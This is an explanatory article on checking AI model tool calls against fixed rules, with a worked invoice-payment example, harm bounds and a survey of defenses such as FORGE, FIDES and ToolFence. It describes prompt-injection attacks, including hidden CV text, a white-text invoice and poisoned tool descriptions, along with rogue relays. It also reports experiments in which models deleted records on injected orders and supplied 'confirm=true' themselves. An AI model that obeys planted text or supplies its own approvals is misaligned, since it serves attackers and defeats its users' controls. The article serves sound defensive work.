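# Checking AI recommendations against fixed rules, and alerts that an assistant has changed

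## How a recommendation becomes an action, and how an assistant is compromised

An AI assistant is a language model together with the software that gives it instructions, data and tools. Companies use assistants to process invoices, change who may open which files and run commands on servers. The assistant produces recommendations, which are outputs that propose a specific action for a person or a program to carry out. Recommendations can be mistaken. An outsider can also make them harmful by getting text into the model's input or tampering with the software around it.

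One way to limit the damage is to treat every recommendation as a request for permission. A policy check, a program outside the model, compares each proposed action with written rules and returns one of three results: allow, deny or ask a person. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, and it doesn't rely on any model's judgement. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) divide the process into three steps. The model proposes an action by choosing from a finite list and filling in the details, the check decides whether to allow it, and a separate component executes whatever is allowed. Bhattarai and Vu trace the idea to the "reference monitor" of the early 1970s, a component that every security-relevant operation in a computer had to pass through.

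Writing the rules into the model's instructions does not enforce them. A developer can tell a model never to pay more than $50,000, and it will usually comply, but the prompt only describes what the developer wants. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* says that relying on a prompt in this way confuses guidance with enforcement.

### From output to action

Suppose an accounts assistant concludes that the company should pay a supplier $7,200. It might write a sentence recommending the payment, which a clerk reads before entering the payment on the bank's website. It might fill in a payment form for the clerk to check and submit. Or it might produce a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and a program might then make the payment with nobody watching.

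When a model calls a function, the application runs it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the sequence for developers. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available functions, each with a schema (a formal description of the arguments it takes). The model returns a function name and arguments. The application runs the matching code, sends the result back, and receives either a final reply or further calls. The application has full control between receiving the call and running the code, so a developer can put an enforcement point there (a place in the software where a proposed action waits until the policy check returns a result).

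A developer can also check earlier, before the recommendation is displayed or when the clerk confirms the action. A check before display can withhold or flag a recommendation before anyone reads it, but it can't control what happens once the text is on the screen. It is the only check the assistant's developer can offer when the clerk will act in an unconnected system. A check at confirmation examines the form as the clerk is about to submit it, so it also covers the clerk's own edits. A check at execution examines the final arguments, whichever path they took. This is the check to build first, because if anything alters the payment after the clerk clicks, the earlier checks will have approved a different payment from the one the bank is about to receive.

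Applications also often don't ask a person to confirm an action. Many assistants get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools on outside servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs calls to these tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the arguments before sending them, but it requires neither. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to MCP tools, and found no approval step in the default setup of 32 of them. By the same study's estimate, about 90% of the servers' tools that can do irreversible things have no confirmation step of their own. Programmers can add approval in 12 of the 16 developer kits, but they have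 to do so themselves.

These checks only work if the action is in a structured form. A program can compare a number with a limit, but it cannot reliably find the number in "please settle up with Acme as discussed". An article on agent security from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, argues that if the action arrives as prose, only another language model can parse it, which brings back the uncertainty the check was supposed to remove. So a consequential action has to reach the check as a typed tool call. Where the source material is unavoidably prose, such as an email asking for "their balance", the model may extract an amount, but the check should compare that amount with the company's own records, not with what the email claimed. Some judgements, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, cannot be checked against a limit, and for these the article recommends human review and keeping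 the consequences reversible.

### Three routes to a compromised assistant

An assistant is compromised when its outputs serve someone other than its user. The easiest way to compromise one is to plant instructions in data it will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. David C explains that a model has no internal division between instructions and data; it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Markers that label one passage as the developer's and another as a document do not solve this problem because, as Bhattarai and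 Vu point out, the markers are tokens too and an attacker can type them.

Yao and colleagues ran a small experiment showing that one line of injected text can be enough to misdirect an assistant. A user asked the assistant to list some notes and delete an old draft, and the returned list included an extra line telling it to delete the tax records as well. Of five low-cost models, four deleted the records in 479 of 960 runs, and one never did. When the delete tool carried only a warning label, all 180 attempted deletions went through, so the records were safe only if the model didn't try to delete them. Another version of the tool refused to delete unless the call included the argument "confirm=true". The models added that argument in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the injected text hadn't mentioned it. Because a model can add the argument itself, its presence doesn't show that the user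 approved the deletion. This weakness exists whatever the failure rate, though the rates measured here may not apply to stronger models.

An attacker can instead hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security firm Invariant Labs with naming this attack and two related ones: the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after the user has approved it, and "tool shadowing", in which one tool's description alters how the assistant uses another. Rug pulls have a precedent in voice assistants. A study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, summarised in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), found that developers could change a skill's back end after Amazon had approved it. MCP provides for a notice when a server's list of tools changes, but the notice does not describe the change, and a dishonest server can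 leave it unsent. According to *SchemaCaps* (2026), the agent mode of the code editor VS Code identifies a tool by its name, so the user's approval still applies after a change in the arguments that the tool accepts. An ordinary update can therefore widen what the assistant can do, even with no attacker involved.

The third route is the model itself. Many companies reach a model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to several providers, often at a lower price. The relay ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole exchange passes through it in plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an assistant cannot tell from outside whether the relay returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. A relay can therefore send the request to a weaker model, or rewrite the tool call on the way back, without the assistant detecting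 it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found relays in operation that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

It is much less clear how often this happens. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays and compared the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official service for at least one model, against two of the ten that charged the same or more. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and a difference in answers does not prove that a relay swapped the model, since altered settings or cached replies would also produce one. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off, but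 none did so when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The team confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses, but those responses came from harmless, one-off requests, so the team would have missed a relay that attacks only when it receives real credentials or handles a long working session. A company therefore has to run the policy check on its own side of the relay, after the last point at which anyone else can change the tool call.

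### The confused deputy

None of these routes requires the attacker to break into the bank or steal a password. The assistant already has the permissions, so the attacker only has to redirect it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had given a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because it had permission to write in the directory, and the billing information was lost.

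Every part of the system had worked as its designers intended. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the company to write statistics and authority from the user to write debugging output, but it could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but would have none for the billing file and so could not direct the compiler to write there.

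An assistant that reads invoices is in the compiler's position. Its employer gave it the power to pay, but strangers write some of the text that steers it. *AgentCap* (2026) observes that an injection need not get past an authorisation check if it can redirect an assistant that is already authorised. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler by making it declare whose authority it was using, but a language model cannot do this reliably because it receives everything in a single stream of text. He concludes that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and that they should plan for an attacker who can directly use the assistant's tools.

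He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is a good rule for an assistant that sorts email. Applied strictly to an accounts assistant, it would remove the power to pay as soon as the assistant opened a supplier's invoice, so the assistant couldn't do its job. An accounts assistant has to keep some authority while reading untrusted text, and something outside the assistant has to limit that authority.

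### An accounts assistant and its rules

The O'Reilly article includes a short set of rules for a purchasing agent: approved vendors only, a ceiling of $50,000, and a person's approval above $10,000. These rules, plus a daily cap, form a policy for an accounts assistant that recommends invoice payments. The check goes down the table row by row and returns the answer from the first row that matches.

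| Proposed payment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Vendor is not on the approved list | Deny |
| More than $50,000 | Deny |
| More than $10,000, up to $50,000 | Ask a person |
| Up to $10,000, but would take automatic payments over $40,000 in a rolling 24 hours | Ask a person |
| Up to $10,000, within that total | Allow |

The assistant has one tool, which takes a vendor, an invoice number and an amount, but deliberately not a bank account. OpenAI advises developers not to have a model fill in arguments the program already has, and the company's vendor register already holds the account details. If the assistant could supply them, an attacker could name an approved vendor but substitute their own account.

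On Tuesday at 10:00, an invoice for $7,200 arrives from Northfield Paper, an approved vendor. The assistant reads it and issues a tool call with the vendor, the invoice number and the amount. The enforcement point holds the call. The check finds Northfield on the list and the amount under $10,000. The company's ledger shows $18,500 in automatic payments since 10:00 on Monday, and the new payment would bring that to $25,700. The check allows the call, and the program pays the account on file.

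That afternoon another invoice arrives with a paragraph in white text on a white background, claiming that Northfield has merged into a new firm, Northfield Group, that $48,000 is due today, and that the finance director has waived the usual review. The assistant accepts all of this, writes a persuasive explanation and issues a tool call to pay Northfield Group $48,000. The check denies the payment because Northfield Group is not on the vendor list. The explanation has no effect because the check takes only the vendor, the amount and the ledger as inputs. The denial also leaves a record, and David C recommends watching for failed calls, since attackers usually need several tries.

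A better-informed attacker would have had a better chance with a $48,000 request to pay Northfield Paper itself, which would have gone to a clerk who might have believed the explanation. A made-up $9,900 invoice from Northfield would have been paid without going to a clerk, but into Northfield's real account, so few attackers would profit unless they worked there. The check limits what fraud can cost but does not detect it, and the limit holds only if the list, the ledger and the enforcement point are sound.

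### Authority, ability and two kinds of alert

Two fields use the word "capability" differently. For Hardy, and for recent systems such as *AgentCap*, a capability is a grant of permission, whereas AI developers who run "capability evaluations" are measuring what a model is competent to do. To keep the two meanings separate, "authority" here means the set of actions that the assistant's tools, credentials and rules let it carry out, and "ability" means what the underlying model is competent to do with that authority. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine whose ability to administer medication does not give it permission to do so in a clinic. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for software, where a research assistant may be able to construct a valid order to a broker even though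 its rules forbid it to place one.

An assistant's authority and its model's ability can change independently. If the company raises the automatic limit from $10,000 to $20,000, the accounts assistant gains authority, but the model is no more capable. If the company switches to a stronger model, the table of rules stays the same, but the assistant may write explanations that more clerks accept, or find a series of small permitted payments that the people who wrote the rules never considered.

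Fixed rules do not detect changes in an assistant's authority, ability or behaviour, so a compromised assistant can keep doing whatever the rules permit until somebody notices. A capability-change alert is a notice that an assistant's authority or ability differs from what someone last approved. It can trigger re-approval, in which a person confirms the changed tool or permission again. A regime-shift alert is a notice that an assistant's pattern of behaviour has changed, as when an accounts assistant that used to propose payments of all sizes begins to propose many of $9,900.

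## What a fixed check can guarantee, and under which conditions

A policy check can guarantee that some actions never happen, whatever the model proposes, provided the software around it meets certain conditions. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out these conditions for the reference monitor: it must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

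A company can easily break these conditions by accident. If the accounts assistant can also run commands on a machine that stores the bank password, a hostile instruction could make it pay through the bank's own interface, bypassing the check. If the assistant can edit the vendor register, it could add a vendor at 14:00 and pay it at 14:01 without changing the rules. The data the check reads therefore needs the same protection as the check itself. The policy here has only five rows, so a tester can try amounts on either side of each boundary, such as $10,000.00 and $10,000.01. A policy with several hundred rules is much harder to test.

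Anderson's three conditions apply to the program that enforces the rules, not to the quality of the rules, so a program that meets all three will enforce a badly chosen limit as reliably as a sensible one. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* distinguishes the "protection system", which specifies who may do what, from the reference monitor, which enforces that specification.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

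Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce at most safety properties if it watches a single run of a program and can only stop that run. Safety properties are rules that some bad event never happens. A run that breaks one does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "No payment above $50,000" is a safety property, and so is "no payment to a vendor before a clerk has approved that vendor". The second rule depends on earlier events, which the monitor can record.

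A fixed check can't enforce a rule like "Pay every valid invoice eventually". However long an invoice has been waiting, the assistant might still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor never has a point at which to step in, and blocking actions wouldn't get the invoice paid. A check that denied every payment would satisfy every safety property in the accounts policy, so a check's guarantees are worth little without separate evidence that the work still gets done.

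Secrecy is also difficult to guarantee. Whether an email gives away a secret depends on whether the email would have been different if the secret had been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, but the monitor has only one. Systems that track data can therefore provide only a weaker kind of secrecy.

### The authorisation theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee for assistants as a theorem. Let A be the finite list of actions that the model may propose, and let σ(a, p, c) be the check's answer for action a with arguments p in context c. The context includes who is asking, the session and the data's security labels. If σ is deterministic, uses no language model and checks every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run if it is outside A or if σ returns "deny" for it.

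An action can execute only by passing through the gate, and the gate passes only actions in A for which σ returns "allow". This holds for every possible output, including those produced by injected text, a hostile tool description or a dishonest relay. Testing a model's behaviour can't give the same guarantee, because tests cover only the cases that somebody tried. But the theorem holds only when its conditions are met, and nearly all the practical difficulty is in meeting them.

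The context c is the easiest part to overlook. An assistant that can edit the vendor register can get around the check without executing a denied action. It makes a permitted edit, which changes c, and then a permitted payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) excludes the most dangerous version of this by assumption, since its guarantee doesn't cover any policy that lets an assistant modify the policy or the enforcing program. A company would also have to exclude policies that let the assistant modify the vendor register or the ledger.

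The theorem also depends on the component that carries out approved actions. If that component translates "pay invoice 881" into the wrong bank instruction, the action that happens is not the one σ approved. Bhattarai and Vu count this component among the parts that everyone has to trust, along with the proposal parser, the policy engine, the log, and the code that handles security labels.

σ has only two answers, so "ask a person" needs an extra step. Bhattarai and Vu treat the user's confirmation as a separate action in the list. The check can then guarantee that somebody confirmed a $30,000 payment, but not that they read the invoice. And the whole claim is limited to what Bhattarai and Vu call authorisation security. Someone who is allowed to send emails can send a harmful one, and so can an assistant acting for them.

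Bhattarai and Vu argue that using a second language model to do the checking couldn't give the same guarantee, because some text will always fool a classifier that has learned to separate commands from data by their content. Their proof is a sketch, and it comes close to assuming that every learned classifier can be fooled. The case for σ doesn't depend on their proof, because someone can read a fixed rule and work out what it does for every input, and there is no comparable way to be sure about a learned classifier.

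### The Open Agent Passport, line by line

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) publishes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification that shows what such a check looks like as a program. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the reference implementation. Each assistant has a passport, a signed record of what it may do and within what limits. Each kind of action has a policy pack, which lists the conditions for refusing it. The program runs these fifteen lines for every tool call.

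| Lines | What the program does | What this takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Denies the call unless the passport is active | Somebody updates the status promptly, and the key that signs passports is safe |
| 3–4 | Denies the call unless the passport lists this kind of action | Each tool carries the right label |
| 5–7 | Looks up the policy pack, and denies the call if there is none | The lookup returns the intended version |
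| 8–9 | Denies the call if the passport's assurance level is too low | The identity checks behind the level were sound |
| 10–12 | Tries each rule in the pack, and denies the call if any rule's condition is true | The rules cover every harmful call of this kind |
| 13–14 | Sends the call to a person if the passport requires approval | Somebody has built the approval step |
| 15 | Allows the call | The software running the assistant called the check and obeys the answer |

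The program denies any action that the passport doesn't list, but allows any argument that no rule rejects. The sample pack for refunds has three rules, which refuse a refund if the amount is over the limit, the currency isn't supported or the reason code isn't on a list. The pack requires the amount to be a number but doesn't require it to be positive. A refund of minus $500 would pass all three rules, and what happened next would depend on the payment service.

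The assurance level in lines 8–9 ranges from a self-declared identity to one backed by bank statements. It is evidence about who registered the assistant, but an assistant with a fully verified owner can still read a poisoned invoice. The approval setting in lines 13–14 is a single switch for the whole passport, so it couldn't express the accounts policy, which sends only some payments to a clerk. The reference implementation doesn't include the approval step yet, so companies that need it have to build it into their own applications.

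Uchibeke argues that the algorithm has five properties: it is deterministic, every valid input gets a decision, failures lead to denial, no call runs without an "allow", and every decision leaves a signed record. The algorithm alone can't guarantee the fourth, as Uchibeke acknowledges, because the surrounding software must call the check every time, which is Anderson's first condition. The third depends on configuration, since an operator can choose to allow calls while the authorisation service is down.

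The sample passport also sets a limit of $5,000 per payment and a cap of $25,000 per day. The published rules can enforce the payment limit but not the daily cap. By design, they only compare the call's arguments with the passport, so they can't account for what the assistant has already spent.

### The harm bound for the accounts assistant

That missing total matters a lot when estimating the damage. The harm bound is the largest loss possible if the check works and every recommendation is hostile.

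The $10,000 limit on automatic payments does not by itself bound the total harm, because it doesn't limit the number of payments. If an attacker who controls the assistant made one $10,000 payment a second, the company would lose $36 million in an hour, or everything in the account if it held less.

The accounts policy has a cap as well. Call it C, here $40,000, and recall that automatic payments in any 24-hour period can't exceed it. Divide a compromise lasting T hours into consecutive blocks of 24 hours, with a shorter block at the end if necessary. The number of blocks is T/24, rounded up, and no block can contain more than C. So

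loss ≤ C × ⌈T/24⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. An attacker can reach this bound by making four payments of $10,000 immediately and four more every 24 hours. If a compromise begins at 18:00 on Friday and someone stops the assistant at 09:00 on Monday, T is 63 and the bound is $120,000.

The rolling period matters. Many systems would use a calendar-day cap because it is simpler to program, but that cap resets at midnight, so an attacker could spend $40,000 at 23:58 and another $40,000 at 00:01. A compromise of T hours can touch one more calendar day than it has 24-hour blocks, so the bound is always higher by C, which doubles it for short compromises.

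| Rule for automatic payments | Ten minutes | 63 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment, no cap | No bound | No bound | No bound |
| The same, with $40,000 per calendar day | $80,000 | $160,000 | $1,240,000 |
| The same, with $40,000 in any 24 hours | $40,000 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |

Even in the best row, the total loss grows for as long as the compromise lasts. A cap limits how fast money can leave, and alerts can shorten the compromise.

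The bound fails if the ledger is out of date. Suppose the assistant has spent $35,000 of a $40,000 cap and proposes two payments of $5,000 at the same time. If both checks read the ledger before either payment appears in it, both will pass and the total will reach $45,000. The check has to reserve the money in the same step that approves the payment. Every assistant also has to draw on the same ledger, because three assistants with separate ledgers would have a combined cap of $120,000.

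The bound also leaves out payments that people approve. Each can be up to $50,000, and the policy doesn't limit their number, so a clerk who approves k hostile payments can add as much as $50,000 × k to the total. The bound may also overstate the company's final loss, because it counts all money that leaves the account, including any that an honest vendor later returns.

The harm from permission changes and commands is harder to limit because it has no natural unit. A company can limit its assistant to sharing ten files a day, but one of them might be the payroll, and withdrawing access afterwards doesn't recall copies already made. For actions like these, restricting which files the assistant can share makes more sense than counting them.

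### What a check of single calls misses

A program that looks at one call at a time can miss harm that only a series of calls produces. The simplest case is splitting a large transfer into several small ones. Uchibeke calls this "structuring" and says that a draft of the next OAP version keeps running totals to catch it. But some harmful series have no amounts to add up. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant reads the document, then reads a confidential internal file, then proposes an email to an outside address. Each read is fine on its own, and sending an email often is too, but this email is dangerous because of the two things the assistant read before it.

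A call can also use the right tool with the wrong argument. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this "within-tool hijacking" in *ToolFence*. In their example, a user wants to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but injected text from another source causes the assistant to send the same $100, with the same tool, to another account. A list of permitted tools can't distinguish the two payments. The accounts assistant avoids this particular attack because its payment tool doesn't accept an account number, but an attacker could still change the amount or the invoice number.

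Finally, an action can follow every rule and still be harmful. Paying the made-up $9,900 invoice from an approved vendor is one example, and making an accurate payment for goods that nobody ordered is another. More rules will help with cases that somebody has thought of. For example, a rule could require a matching purchase order, so that the attacker would need to forge an order too.

### Rules that remember earlier steps

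A check can catch a harmful series of actions only if it has a record of what has already happened. FORGE, a system built by Palumbo and colleagues and originally called PCAS, keeps this record as a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point. An arrow runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Nobody can tell which parts of a prompt affected a model's output, so FORGE draws an arrow to the output from every message in the model's history.

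FORGE handles a proposed action as follows.

1. It holds the action and waits until the graph includes everything that led up to it.
2. It collects facts about the action, about the identity behind it (taken from verified credentials) and about the earlier events in the graph.
3. It applies the policy's rules to these facts until no further conclusions follow.
4. If "deny" is among the conclusions, it blocks the action and returns an explanation to the assistant. If "allow" is there without "deny", the action goes ahead. If neither is there, a default that the company has chosen applies.

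Companies write the rules in Datalog, a language from database research. In the supplier's document example, the main rule is `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`. It denies an action that sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data. Other rules pass the last two labels along the arrows, so anything that depends on a tainted event is also tainted, however many steps separate them. The email depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file, so FORGE blocks it. A similar rule can require approval by denying a protected call when the graph contains no approval for it. An accounts department could use this kind of rule to refuse a payment if there is no delivery record or if the assistant has already paid the invoice.

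Because Datalog is less powerful than an ordinary programming language, its evaluation always finishes and gives one result, so an attacker can't write an input that makes the check run forever. OAP's rules are simpler still. They can only compare values and check whether a value is on a list, and they can't follow a chain of influence.

FORGE's guarantee requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor, which is Anderson's condition, and that the recorded facts be accurate. A missing arrow in the graph could hide the confidential file from the rule and let the email go out, while an extra arrow will at worst block something harmless. Keeping the facts accurate takes continuing work, because every tool the company adds later has to report its events correctly.

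ToolFence also keeps state, but it records what the user has authorised and how much of that remains. It uses a Petri net, a model of a process in which tokens sit in places and a step can happen only when the tokens it needs are present. ToolFence's tokens carry values, which may represent the task's progress, the authority the user has granted, or data that tools have returned.

When a user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, ToolFence creates an authority token for one payment of that amount to that recipient. The assistant may then read anything. When it proposes a payment, the monitor checks that the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the token, each sensitive argument has the value or source the token specifies, and the token has uses left. A proposal to pay "Mallory" fails because the recipient doesn't match the token. Even if that name appears in data returned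 by a tool, the data goes into a separate place in the net, where it can't create authority.

If the payment to BillPay passes the check, the monitor reserves the token's only use in the same step, so an identical second call will fail. A receipt then marks the token as used, or releases the use if the payment definitely didn't happen. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved. A rolling cap on the accounts assistant would need the same procedure, reserving dollars instead of uses.

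This works well when the user has named the recipient and the amount, but users don't do that for an assistant that pays invoices as they arrive. ToolFence also lets a token require that a value come from a particular source, such as a specific field in a specific tool's output, and invoice amounts would have to be checked this way. The monitor would then confirm that the amount came from the invoice, but that doesn't help if the attacker wrote the invoice. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the same limit in *TraceGrant*, which describes a system that lets outside data fill gaps in a user's request but never extend it. Their guarantee assumes that the fields supplying important arguments are authentic.

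### Rules that track where data came from

FORGE's labels build on an older idea. In 1976 Dorothy Denning described a mathematical scheme in which every piece of data carries a label that determines where the data may go. Such labels are hard to apply to assistants because the model reads everything together. Once it has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is suspect, and a strict rule would block all further work. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting the job between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two 2025 systems that implement his idea, CaMeL and FIDES.

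CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, starts with a model that sees the user's request but no outside data. As Li and colleagues describe it, this model plans the task, a second model without privileges processes the untrusted data, and a special interpreter carries out the plan. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags before passing the value to a tool. An injected instruction can change a value, but it can't add a step to the plan because the plan has already been made. Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags "capabilities", a different sense of the word from permission or competence.

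*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in Microsoft's system, FIDES, in more detail. Each item of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). When the assistant combines two items, the result is trusted only if both items are, and only people who may read both items may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both. A model's output takes the combined labels of everything in its prompt. Before each tool call, the program compares the labels with the policy. Two typical rules are that an action with consequences may depend only on trusted data, and that a message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

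FIDES puts untrusted results in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, which keeps one email from tainting the whole conversation. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send their three latest emails to a colleague. The model requests the emails, gets back a name such as `#read_emails_0`, and passes that name to the messaging tool. The program fills in the text when it makes the call. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so a hidden instruction in them could not influence either choice. If the user wants a summary, an isolated model with no tools can write one into another variable.

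In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on what the data contains. For these, FIDES lets the isolated model answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so an attacker who controls the email can flip the answer but can't insert an instruction. The company then decides whether to accept one bit of untrusted influence on the action.

The accounts assistant could work this way. The isolated model would read the invoice and return a vendor chosen from the approved list, an invoice number and an amount. The planning model would never read the white text about a merger. The attacker could still choose which approved vendor the company pays and how much, because those answers come from the invoice. The company would therefore still need the payment limit and the cap.

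FIDES uses labels to prevent the assistant from copying confidential data into a message that outsiders can read, but someone who can see which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, might still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because blocking it would mean forbidding almost every public action after the assistant had read anything confidential.

They also assume that the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes much the same of the planning model and the tools. These assumptions exclude two of the three ways to compromise an assistant. If a relay rewrites the planning model's answer, the resulting tool call will be labeled "trusted" because everything in the prompt was trusted. A spending cap works equally well against a relay that rewrites answers and a poisoned invoice,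 because it doesn't depend on why the assistant proposed the payment. Tracking origins can stop attacks that a cap would let through, but it requires more of the system to be trustworthy.

### What "deterministic" covers

With random sampling switched off, a language model may be deterministic in the narrow sense that it returns the same output for the same input. Uchibeke points out that this isn't enough, because an attacker can still look for inputs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary the model has learned. A fixed rule is useful because people can work out its result in advance. It loses some of that advantage if a model supplies the facts it applies to.

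*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns each proposed call and its history into a set of records with a limited range of values, and fixed rules then decide from the records alone. Ordinary code computes some records, such as whether the task permits a tool. A language model fills in others, including the one that states where an argument came from. Simple logic derives a third group from these. The verdict is V(r), where r = α(h, a) is the set of records for history h and action a. V is deterministic, but α depends partly on a model's judgement. If an injected email causes the model to record falsely that the user supplied an account number, V will reliably return the wrong verdict.

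Before deployment, Zhang and colleagues test the rules with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. They use it to look for any combination of records that the rules would allow but a stated security requirement would forbid. If Z3 proves that there is none, the rules meet that requirement for every possible set of records. This test would catch a gap that a human reviewer missed, but it can't establish that a record is true. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk of false records by asking the model narrow questions with a fixed set of answers and using the rules to make the decision. They are right that this leaves less room for error than asking a model whether the action is safe, but errors are still possible in the records an attacker would most like to change.

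In ToolFence, a model helps write the rules. At the start of each task, it turns the user's request into authority tokens. It receives only the request and a reviewed list of tools, so injected text can't reach it at this stage, though it may still misinterpret the request. The risk is greater later, when the assistant proposes a call that no token covers. ToolFence can refer that call to another isolated model, which may approve it and add a new token. Li and colleagues included this step because an initial plan often omits something the task needs. But the reviewing model receives the call's proposed arguments, which an attacker may have chosen, and the monitor enforces any new token as strictly as those created from the user's request.

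TraceGrant avoids that step. A model drafts a contract from the user's request before the assistant reads anything from outside, ordinary code tests the draft, and nothing can widen it afterwards. A task will therefore fail if it turns out to need a kind of action the contract doesn't cover. FORGE can be fully deterministic, but a company can also link its rules to a classifier or have a model translate a written policy into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues say such a translation carries no guarantee, and they recommend testing that every requirement has a rule and every rule is based on a requirement.

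A check can also treat the facts as uncertain from the start. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns probabilities to the basic facts about a run and uses them to calculate, for example, how likely it is that a piece of data is sensitive. This avoids recording a guess as a certainty. However, someone still has to decide what probability of a violation is acceptable, and the company no longer has a guarantee that the forbidden action will never happen.

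The accounts policy also relies on values from a model, since the assistant fills in the vendor and the amount. But these values are instructions for the payment itself. If the assistant enters $7,200 for a $2,700 invoice, the check tests $7,200, the program pays it and the ledger records it. The assistant can't get a larger payment through by understating the amount, because the vendor would receive only the smaller amount. The origin of an argument is different, because the action can go ahead in the same way even if the record of that origin is false. A harm bound should therefore rest on values that the action itself fixes or that the company's own systems supply.

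## Controlled tests: attacks on assistants behind a policy check

The authorisation theorem covers every possible output of a model, but it doesn't establish whether a company's rules stop the attacks that matter, or how much ordinary work they also block. Researchers study both questions by giving an assistant tasks, planting attacks in the data it reads, and comparing the results with and without a policy check.

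### How the tests work

Most of these studies use AgentDojo, a test set that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, and each setting has its own list of attacker goals. The tester pairs a task with a goal and hides an instruction in an email, web page or other tool result that the assistant will read during the task. A program then checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the assistant finished the user's task.

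Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets the intended result. Task completion is the share of user tasks that the assistant finishes. Researchers measure it both with and without attacks. Judging a check requires both scores, because a check that denied every call would have the best possible attack success score, 0%, but task completion would also be close to 0%.

An attack succeeds only if the injected text misleads the model, the check allows the resulting call and the tool carries it out, so the success rate depends on both the model and the check. When Zhang and colleagues ran AgentDojo with no defence, attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 6.9% of runs across four models, which left few for a check to prevent. The harm bound assumes that every recommendation is hostile, a much harsher condition than these tests create.

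The testers also choose the attacks in advance, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence can often get past it.

### Attack success and task completion side by side

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a set of permitted calls for each task and revises it as the assistant learns more. A solver checks whether each revision would permit any new call. If it would, the revision needs approval. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), whose tasks span ten fields including finance, law and healthcare, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues also say that the assistant remained about as useful as before.

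For ActGov, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft rules over ten rounds from half of the attack cases, with people reviewing the drafts. They then froze the rules and tested them on the other half. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded with any of the four models, while task completion fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. They also used AgentDyn, a harder set of 60 tasks in which the assistant often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. There, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, and task completion fell by 0 to 17 points.

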